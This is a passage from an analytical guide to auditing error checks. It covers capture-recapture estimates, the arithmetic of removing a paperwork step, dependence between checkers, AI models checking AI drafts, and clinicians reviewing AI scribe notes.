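The third method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same documents without seeing each other's marks, and the auditor compares their lists. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists.

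| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First reviewer missed it | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The second reviewer found half of the 40 errors that the first reviewer found. If she also found half of all errors, the 30 she found in total are half of them, so there are 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists contain 50 different errors, so both reviewers missed about ten. If the first reviewer is the person who does the check now, the current check catches 40 out of 60 errors, or 67 per cent. A standard approximation puts the 95 per cent interval for the total number of errors at about 50 to 70.

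Biologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspection to 1992. Engineers used it to estimate how many defects were left in a document, so they could decide whether to inspect it again.

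The formula's weak point is its assumption that all errors are equally easy to find. Imagine 100 errors, half easy and half hard. Each reviewer independently finds 40 of the 50 easy ones and 10 of the 50 hard ones. On average, they will share 32 easy errors and two hard ones, so the formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. That implies that neither reviewer found about eight of the errors, when the actual number is 34. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of easy errors, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

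Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. With four or five inspectors, the versions that allow for some defects being easier to find than others were typically off by 5 to 16 per cent.

Most organisations can't spare four people to read the same form. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested estimates from two people by simulating 48 combinations of inspectors and defects. They recommend Douglas Chapman's small correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In the example above, 41 × 31 / 21 − 1 is 59.5, almost the same as before. The correction matters more when the lists are short, because the simple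 formula gives no estimate if they have no errors in common. Even the corrected estimate can be far too low after a poor inspection. Two reviewers who find three and two errors, with none in common, get an estimate of 11 even if the document contains 100. El-Emam and Laitenberger still found that the corrected estimate led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. An auditor can treat the estimate as a minimum, and has little need for a more precise figure if that minimum is already alarming.

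Some mistakes push the estimate up instead. If one reviewer writes "dose too high" and the other "wrong units" about the same order, the auditor may count two errors. Overlooking five of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80. Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of error also raise the estimate, because they find fewer of the same errors than they would by chance. The auditor should match errors by their place in the document and estimate the number of each main type separately.

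Using two AI tools as the reviewers is cheap but risky, since they may miss the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judging 1,000 items provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some pairs of tools overlap less. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and measured how much six AI systems overlapped in the ones they caught, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical catches. Most kinds of system scored between 0.2 and 0.54, and two of the best had an overlap close to 0 on errors in citations and numbers. An organisation can measure the overlap between its own tools by first testing them on planted errors.

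Agreement between tools cannot replace that test. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four AI systems look for certain loan conditions in companies' annual filings. If a person had read only the filings on which the systems disagreed, they would have left about 89 per cent of the filings unread and missed any mistake in them that all four systems had made.

### When errors are rare and severe

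A log with a follow-up sample suits errors that turn up every week. Using two reviewers suits long documents, such as specifications or drawings, that contain many errors. Neither method works well for rare errors that could kill someone.

Suppose one order in 2,000 contains a tenfold overdose. A ward with 1,000 orders every four weeks would see one about every eight weeks, so its log could stay empty for months whether the clerk catches all of them or none. Two reviewers would have to read about 40,000 orders to find 20. Planting errors is the only one of the three methods that can produce enough cases, but the planted errors must stay rare. At one per 200 orders, planting 50 would take 10,000 orders, or 40 weeks on that ward. Four similar wards could finish in ten weeks, though the result would be an average across all four. If the hospital can't wait that long, it can plant errors more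 often in a shorter test and treat the catch rate as an upper estimate.

Planted errors show what share of overdoses the step would catch, but not how often doctors order overdoses. That rate has to come from past incidents and audits, preferably at several hospitals over several years.

For the worst errors, even a long test may not be reassuring enough. A clerk who catches 300 overdoses in a row could still be missing one in 100. If that is too many, the hospital should spend the money on something that makes the error harder to commit, such as a pump that refuses the dose.

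## Calculating what a removed step costs

The seventh step of the audit uses the catch rates to estimate how many more or fewer errors will get through once the paperwork step is removed. The calculation is short, but it requires knowing how many errors the paperwork step itself adds, which few organisations measure.

### Errors caught and errors added

Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 drug orders a year, and 500 of them contain an error when the doctor finishes writing. (All the hospital figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.) A clerk copying the orders catches 30 per cent of the errors that reach her, the pharmacist catches 60 per cent, and the nurse at the bedside catches 40 per cent. They therefore miss 70, 40 and 60 per cent. If the checks are independent, the number of residual errors is

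500 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 84.

If software takes over the copying and makes no mistakes, nobody does the clerk's check, and 500 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 120 errors get through each year. This is 36 more than with the clerk, but the comparison is not yet complete.

But the clerk may also make mistakes when she copies. If she adds 100 errors, the pharmacist and the nurse together miss 24 per cent of them, so another 24 get through and the old total rises to 108. The software then causes 12 extra errors a year instead of 36.

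| Errors the clerk adds | Residual errors with the clerk | Residual errors without her | Effect of removing the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 120 | 36 more |
| 100 | 108 | 120 | 12 more |
| 150 | 120 | 120 | None |
| 200 | 132 | 120 | 12 fewer |

The clerk catches 150 errors, so removing the copying step makes no net difference if copying also adds 150. Copying protects patients only if it adds fewer errors than the clerk catches. Later checks change the size of the difference but not its direction, provided they catch the clerk's mistakes as readily as the doctor's, which they may not. A pharmacist can spot a tenfold overdose whoever wrote it, but if the clerk copies a sensible dose from the wrong line, nothing on the form looks odd.

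The same calculation works for any step:

extra residual errors = (E × c + S − A) × M

Replacing a step with software lets (E × c + S − A) × M extra errors past the later checks. E is the number of errors reaching the step, c is the share it catches, S is the number of errors the software will add, A is the number the present step adds, and M is the share of errors that the later checks miss. If the step catches 150 errors and adds 100, and the later checks miss 24%, software that adds no errors would let through 12 extra errors. If the software misreads 30 handwritten orders, the result rises to (150 + 30 − 100) × 0.24, or about 19.

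An added total of 100 is realistic for at least one ward, since the extra transcription in Hamadan caused 22 errors in 2,297 orders, or about 96 in 10,000. The catch rate is also uncertain. The follow-up sample described earlier put it between 12 and 48 per cent, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 60 to 240 added errors. A hospital whose clerk adds 100 could not yet tell whether the software would help or harm, and should check more orders before deciding. It can go ahead if she adds 300, because that is above the whole range.

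The calculation also depends on the pharmacist reading as carefully as before. If her catch rate fell to 50 per cent because she trusted the typed orders, 150 errors would get through, which is a bigger increase than removing the clerk causes.

### When two checks fail together

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the checks are independent. Suppose mechanics omit a certain step once in 1,000 tasks, and an inspector misses 10 per cent of the omissions. If the checks are independent, one omission goes undetected in every 10,000 tasks. More will go undetected if whatever misled the mechanic also misleads the inspector.

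*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives formulas for the probability that the inspector misses an error the mechanic has made. In these formulas, N is the probability that the inspector would miss an error if the mechanic's work had no influence on him.

| Dependence | Formula | Inspector misses, if N is 10% | Escapes in 10,000 tasks |
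|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, which has a weight of one-twentieth under low dependence, one-seventh under moderate and one-half under high. All ten omissions would escape without an inspection. An independent inspection stops nine of them, and a highly dependent one stops four or five.

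Swain and Guttmann suggest choosing a level of dependence by looking at how close the two tasks are in time and place, and how similar the two people are in training and status. They illustrate the levels with a person checking her own tax return. If she adds up a column again immediately in the same order, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up makes it low, and repeating the work a day later without looking at the first answer makes the arithmetic practically independent. But the delay will not help with an ambiguous instruction, because she will probably read it the same way again. At Huntington, where the inspector had helped decide which steps to skip, dependence for those steps was close to complete.

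A written procedure can make an inspection look far more independent than it is. At one assembly plant in the handbook, an inspector was supposed to look up how tight a bolt should be and then watch the meter on the wrench. Instead he asked the assembler for the figure. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector, not the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed this inspection caught the nominal 90 per cent of errors would have underestimated the failures by a factor of ten.

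The formulas suit small probabilities and rest on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried weights of roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but dropped them because even low dependence then gave results much too far from independence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the final weights had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. (THERP is the handbook's method.) Their estimates, from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, range from about 20 to 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate comes from only one or two double failures, and the eight include no pair without a double failure, which pushes the figures up.

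An organisation that has planted errors can estimate the weight for its own checks with Yang and Park's formula:

weight = (m − wN) / (w × (1 − N))

Here w is the number of errors the first checker missed, and m is the number of those that the second checker also missed. Suppose the first checker misses 40 planted errors and the second misses 16 of them, although she misses only 10 per cent of errors in documents nobody else has checked. The weight is then (16 − 4)/(40 × 0.9), or one-third, which lies between moderate and high dependence.

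The formulas are less useful on the ward, where each check misses 40 per cent of errors or more. Low dependence would raise the pharmacist's miss rate only from 40 to 43 per cent. Showing her test copies of the orders the clerk corrected is more informative. Suppose she catches 60 per cent of the errors the clerk misses but 90 per cent of those the clerk catches, because both of them notice outlandish doses. Without the clerk's check, the pharmacist misses 15 of the 150 errors the clerk used to catch, and the nurse misses nine of those 15. Removing the clerk's step lets these nine through but prevents the 24 errors that came from copying, so the total falls from 108 to 93, whereas it would have risen if the pharmacist and clerk did not tend to catch the same errors.

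### An AI that checks an AI's draft

Dependence between errors matters most when an organisation has one AI system draft a record and the same system, or a similar one, check it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 drafts contain an error, and the checker missed 10 per cent of errors in a test on documents written by people. Multiplying gives 20 missed errors, which is probably far too low because the checker may make the same mistakes as the drafting system.

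In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers. At that rate, 142 of the 200 errors would remain. A leading model checking text may do much better. But the models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, a problem that greater strictness alone would not remove. After adjusting for how lenient each model was, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for its own wrong answers. At those odds, a model that accepts 20 per cent of another model's errors would accept between 37 and 68 per cent of its own.

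Hiding the draft from the checker doesn't solve this. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first answer, the models repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, in 79.0 per cent of cases, like the taxpayer who misreads the same instruction again a day later.

A different model helps, but less than its separate name and maker suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be common to several models.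 In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how such overlap enters the calculation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

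p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and at most 5 per cent of the time. Across 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families, using one way of reading the models' internal activity. With those correlations, the formula gives shared error rates of 2.9 and 2.2 per cent. Choosing a checker from another family would therefore remove about a quarter of the shared errors, but would still leave over four times as many as independence predicts.

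The measured benefit of using models from different families was smaller still. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. Under a second way of reading the models, the different-family pairs accepted more. Accuracy varied so much between models that it often mattered more than family. These models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

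In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested something closer to a real review, with 150 errors planted in code and documents that an AI had written. Two separate reviews by the same AI model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's leading model raised this to 56.7 per cent. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original one. An organisation choosing a checker should therefore look first at how many errors each candidate catches in the kind of drafts it will check.

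Adding more models also has limited value. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. The vendor of a system with three AI checkers shouldn't estimate its combined miss rate by multiplying the three individual rates. Swain and Guttmann likewise gave no credit for more than two human checkers on a routine task.

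Engineers met the same problem with ordinary software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than expected by chance. Later work found that using several versions could improve reliability even when their failures weren't independent. A second AI can also be worth having, as long as the organisation bases its calculation on the catch rate it measures for the pair.

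The calculation also needs a separate line for omissions. *One note in three* (2026) reports how well AI checkers given both the transcript and the note could tell faulty AI scribe notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained added or altered material, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests that this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. It cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86.3 per cent of the errors in scribes' notes.

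Suppose 120 of the 200 errors in the drafts are omissions, and the checker catches 10 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest, which are added or altered facts. It catches 76 errors and misses 124. Someone who had tested it only on added or altered facts would have expected it to miss 40.

More specific questions can improve the check. Jin and colleagues got the model to accept fewer wrong answers by having it look for one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. For omissions in notes, *One note in three* describes an improved prompt that flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with something missing and 6.2 per cent of the clean ones. That is a useful gain, but the prompt still missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

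### Severity and the time saved

The calculation so far has counted every error equally, but weighting errors by severity can reverse the result. Swain and Guttmann left the importance of an error as a value judgement, often for people in authority to make. An auditor can make that easier by showing them which judgements would change the decision.

In the example with independent checks, if the clerk adds 200 copying errors, removing her step cuts residual errors by 12. Removal lets through 36 more of the doctors' errors, and because she notices wild doses best, nine of these could do serious harm. It also eliminates 48 residual copying errors, but these are mostly wrong times and misspelt names, and only two could do serious harm. On balance, removal prevents 19 minor errors and adds seven serious ones. This is better only if a serious error is less than 2.7 times as bad as a minor one (19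 divided by 7). Few managers would weight serious errors that low, so they can decide to keep the check without agreeing on an exact weight.

The comparison should also include the time saved. If copying takes two minutes an order, the software saves 333 hours a year. Westbrook and colleagues measured 6.4 minutes for a double-check, so this is enough time for about 3,100 checks of the most dangerous drugs. Using the time this way would make the software worth having if the checks stopped at least seven serious errors that now get through. But the software frees clerks rather than nurses, so the hospital would have to pay nurses to do the checks. If it plans to keep the money instead, the managers should compare the saving directly with the seven serious errors.

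### A step that should go

On another ward, a nurse retypes 10,000 laboratory results a year onto a summary sheet for the doctors. Twenty of the results are wrong when they arrive, usually because someone put the wrong patient's name on a sample. The nurse notices two of these but makes 80 typing errors. The doctors catch half of the wrong results that reach them, so they miss (18 + 80) × 0.5 = 49. If a direct link from the laboratory replaced the retyping, they would miss 20 × 0.5 = 10, or 12 if the link added four errors.

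The hospital does not need to know the nurse's catch rate precisely. Only 20 errors reach her, so even if she caught them all, she would add four times as many as she removed. Mislabelled samples are more dangerous than most typing errors, but her two catches prevent only one residual error a year, while her typing causes 40. A mislabelled result would have to do nearly 40 times as much harm as the average typing error to justify keeping the sheet.

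At one minute per result, the link would also free 167 hours of nursing time. The hospital should install it. The hospital could then set the laboratory's software to flag any result far from the patient's previous one, which might catch some of the mislabelled samples that the nurse missed.

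## Judging the usual substitute: a person reviews and signs an AI draft

When an organisation automates a document that used to catch errors, it usually promises that a professional will still read and sign the draft. The eighth step of the audit is to test that promise. Reviewing can't fully replace writing, because a doctor who no longer writes the note may not have the thoughts that writing it would have prompted. But she could still catch the software's errors, and most organisations count on her to do so.

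Whether a reviewer catches enough of the errors in AI drafts depends on how many errors the drafts contain, what share she corrects, and how many she would have made writing the document herself. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and few studies measure all three.

### Why people accept a finished draft

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to consider everything they already have. It also cites a study of machine-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

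The clearest measurement comes from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
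|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they think comes from a machine, since it used no real AI product. It also used one-word ratings rather than pages of prose. Fluent text could well make the bias stronger, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

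In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect even diligent people to monitor automation poorly. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated the work because they thought operators unreliable, then asked the same operators to monitor the automation. Bainbridge pointed out that even motivated people can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. They also need to know what the process should be doing, and they lose that knowledge when they stop running it themselves. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge doubted that this worked, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

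Her argument about attention applies only partly to drafts, because a doctor spends a few minutes reading a note about a patient she has just seen. Her argument about knowledge applies more fully. A doctor who examined the patient can compare the draft with what she found, but a manager who signs a safety plan for a site he has never visited can judge only whether it sounds right.

Better drafts may also make reviewers worse at catching errors, just as the radiologists in the breast-screening study missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Suppose a scribe's errors fall from ten to two in every 100 notes, and the doctor, who now seldom sees one, catches 30 per cent of them instead of 60. She still misses fewer errors, 1.4 instead of four. Patients are better off, but their safety now depends mainly on the software. If an update raised the number of errors to ten again, the doctor would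 miss seven until she became more careful.

### Why omissions are harder to see

A false statement gives the reader something to question. If a draft says that a patient takes methadone and the doctor knows that he doesn't, she will probably notice the error. To notice an omission, she has to remember the missing fact without any prompt from the text. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same distinction between correcting what is in a note and recognising what is missing from it. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that a note with something missing still reads coherently.

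*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives examples of omissions from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. The doctors rated these omissions 4 and 5 for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 5, yet each draft could have passed for a complete record of a less worrying visit. The doctors found the omissions while answering a survey that asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included, a question doctors don't have to answer when they sign notes in the ordinary way.

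### How many errors reach the reviewer

In *One note in three*, researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Some were recordings, many of them with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others themselves. An AI model searched each of the 565 notes 12 times, looking for a different kind of error in most of the searches, and proposed 5,898 errors that it rated as important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third settling disagreements. The 618 errors that survived were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). They included these:

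- Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient.
- A dose of up to two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets, four times a day, became 500 milligrams four times a day.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead another doctor to withhold it during a heart attack.
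- An electrocardiogram that the patient still had to book appeared as already done.

All four look normal on the page. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which explains some other errors, such as invented names and dates. Excluding those errors, 24.8 per cent of notes still contained an error.

The researchers also measured how much the count depended on their instructions. They took 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, and had the same model judge them twice. The model upheld 9.3 per cent when told to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0 per cent when told to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 per cent. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows what the vendor counted as an error.

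The published figure of 31.3 per cent is probably near the low end. Two clinicians each checked a sample. One upheld 20 of the 21 errors that the models had counted, and the other upheld all 12. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. However, the researchers acknowledge that people who accept almost every item may simply be agreeing with whatever they are shown.

In the summer of 2024, 31 volunteer doctors at Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes on their own visits and rated 356 of the drafts.

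| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) |
| Included something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) |
| Misreported something people did discuss | 33 (9.3%) |
| Any error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected | 19 (5.3%) |

The doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the table leaves out the errors they are most likely to miss when they sign. *One note in three* found omissions in 15.4 per cent of notes, which is close to the Davis figure, but the methods were so different that the agreement may be partly chance. Davis used a 2024 product, and newer scribes may do better, although most of the notes in *One note in three* came from products on sale in August 2026.

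Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so the fair comparison is between AI drafts and notes that doctors write themselves. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a clinician or an AI had written each note, scored the clinicians' notes higher in all five cases. According to The Hospitalist, the widest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. Background noise and a medical mask increased the scribes' disadvantage.

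Those clinicians were not seeing patients as they wrote, so their notes may have been better than the ones they write on a busy afternoon. The scores also covered qualities such as organisation and brevity, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a note contained a false statement. Reddy and colleagues scored the scribes' drafts before any doctor had edited them, so the study shows how much work is left for reviewers but not how well they do it.

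*One note in three* cites a scribe vendor's comparison in which raters looked directly for invented content and found it in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes on the same visits. The vendor had no reason to exaggerate its own product's disadvantage. But the raters answered a single yes-or-no question and could have mistaken something a doctor already knew about the patient for an invention, so the doctors' figure is uncertain, though clearly not zero.

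### What reviewers catch

Two studies counted the errors that doctors left in AI drafts. In the first, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address each error. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

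Physicians who skipped the review explain only part of this result. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but 13 to 15 missed its error, so four to eight must have edited each draft and still left the error in.

The test was a simulation, and the physicians might have taken more care with their own patients. But more than one draft in five was faulty, and if rarer errors are harder to find, the physicians would have missed an even larger share in ordinary work. They missed each of the four errors at about the same rate, so the study doesn't support the idea that omissions are harder to spot, but four drafts are too few to settle the question.

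The second study is a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, published in October 2026. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for 117 children. Doctors prepared discharge documents from standard templates for 59 children and from AI drafts for the other 58. They corrected some types of AI error much better than others.

| Error in the AI drafts | Corrected | Catch rate | 95% interval |
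|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that nothing in the record supported | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

Together these make 24 of 44, or 55 per cent, but an organisation that relied on that average would far overestimate how well its doctors catch wrongly expanded abbreviations and underestimate how well they catch unsupported additions. An unsupported addition stands out to a doctor who knows the case, while a wrong expansion can be much harder to see. In an invented example, "PND" in a note about a child's cough may stand for post-nasal drip, which is usually harmless, or for paroxysmal nocturnal dyspnoea, in which a patient wakes up breathless. Either would make sense in the sentence, and the full words look more authoritative than the shorthand.

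The trial's assessors judged that none of the errors left in the final records was serious, which suggests that many of the errors reviewers miss are harmless. But the trial included only 58 AI-assisted records, so the true share with serious errors could be as high as about 5 per cent. The trial also took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's health after they went home.

Review has worked better with an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record* cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A doctor who dictates a note can spot a wrong word by comparing it with what she meant to say, but she can't check an AI scribe's draft that way because she didn't choose its sentences. Many hospitals also had professional transcriptionists correct dictated notes before doctors signed them,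 so the doctors may not have caught all of those errors themselves.

### Evidence that assisted documents can be better

The best results for reviewed drafts come from hospital discharge notes. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports on a study at a large South Korean hospital. Six emergency physicians each wrote notes for 50 patients by hand and edited AI drafts for the same patients. Other physicians scored the notes from 1 to 5.

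| | Written by hand | AI draft, edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on every measure, though never by more than about a third of a point. Editing lowered the drafts' completeness score from 4.34 to 4.23. The physicians may have cut details that were true but unnecessary, or they may have removed something useful. Either way, the drafts were already fairly complete, and the physicians' review doesn't explain why the edited notes were more complete than the handwritten ones.

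Unlike most reviewers, the physicians had also already worked through each case, because they had written their own note on the patient an hour before they saw the draft. Like the study of Yale students, this one is encouraging about people who think before reading the draft, but it doesn't show how well the physicians would have edited drafts for cases they had not written up.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by AI from the electronic record and half with the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors assessed the summaries without knowing which were which. They would have approved 92 per cent of the AI summaries with only minor changes, and 70 per cent of the clinicians' summaries. This is strong evidence that clinicians' summaries could be much better, but weaker evidence that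 the AI summaries are accurate. Doctors might approve a summary that is fluent but wrong, and the physicians in Biro's study also approved of most of what they sent.

These results may not apply to AI scribes, which work from a conversation rather than a written record. Someone reviewing the Imperial software's draft can open the record to check a doubtful sentence, but a doctor reviewing a scribe's draft can check it only against her memory unless the hospital keeps the recording or transcript.

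### Why edit counts mislead

Edit counts don't reliably show how well someone reviewed an AI draft, because good and bad reviewing can each leave a draft edited or unedited. They are still appealing as proof of review because software can collect them easily. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly measured AI message drafts by edit distance, the amount of text changed before sending.

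| | The draft contained an error | The draft contained no error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed the text | She corrected the error, or changed something else and missed it | She improved the style, or added an error of her own |
| Reviewer changed nothing | She missed the error | She was right to leave it |

Many edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet points, moving a patient's surgical history to another heading and deleting repetition, as well as correcting names, drug doses and details of tests. A count of changed words doesn't separate these corrections from the other edits. A doctor may rewrite 200 words in her own style and leave a wrong dose in place, or prevent an overdose by changing a single digit.

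In the paediatric trial, doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations in place, so a high edit rate doesn't guarantee that reviewers catch errors.

At Davis, the average share of words that each doctor changed in their drafts ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. The doctor at 1.9 per cent may have been careless, had simple cases, or not minded the scribe's style. Doctors left 14.9 per cent of the notes unedited. This isn't necessarily alarming, since the doctors who rated drafts found no problem in 68 per cent of those they rated.

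Taylor suggests watching for changes in edit counts over time as an early sign that doctors have become less vigilant. But a fall in edits could also mean that the drafts have improved, so someone has to read a sample of the drafts to find out which.

User complaints are no better as a measure. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent from within a scribe's app. The 470 doctors used the app for 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of them, fewer than one in 100. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 doctors wrote none. At Davis, where the hospital asked doctors to rate each draft, doctors reported a problem in about a third of the drafts they rated. The hospitals and possibly the products differed, but most of the gap is probably because Davis asked. As Dai and colleagues point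 out, a doctor may correct an error without reporting it.

To measure how well people review AI drafts, an organisation has to keep the unedited drafts for a sample of documents. Someone with the recording or other source marks the errors in each draft, then checks whether each error remains in the signed version. This gives a catch rate for real errors in ordinary work. Checking 100 notes from an AI scribe might take a few days. The organisation doesn't have to tell doctors which notes are in the sample, as long as they know that it takes samples.

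### Questions to ask about a review step

An auditor can ask the following about any step in which a person approves a machine's draft:

- How long does the reviewer have for each draft, and how many does she review in a day?
- What can she check the draft against?
- Does she form her own view before she reads it?
- What can she do if the draft is too poor to correct?
- What share of each type of error does she catch, and who measured it?
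- Who measures it again when the software changes?

**Review takes time.** Simulation studies cited in *For the record* found that clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. If the clinic has already filled that time with extra appointments, she will have to review faster. Carefully reviewing an AI draft may also save little time over writing the document without AI. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which 17 doctors in the eye department wrote documents for simulated patients. Discharge summaries took about a minute less when doctors edited an AI draft than when they wrote from a template, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost.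 Referrals took longer with the AI. An organisation that expects reviewed drafts to save a lot of time may be tacitly assuming that people will not review them thoroughly.

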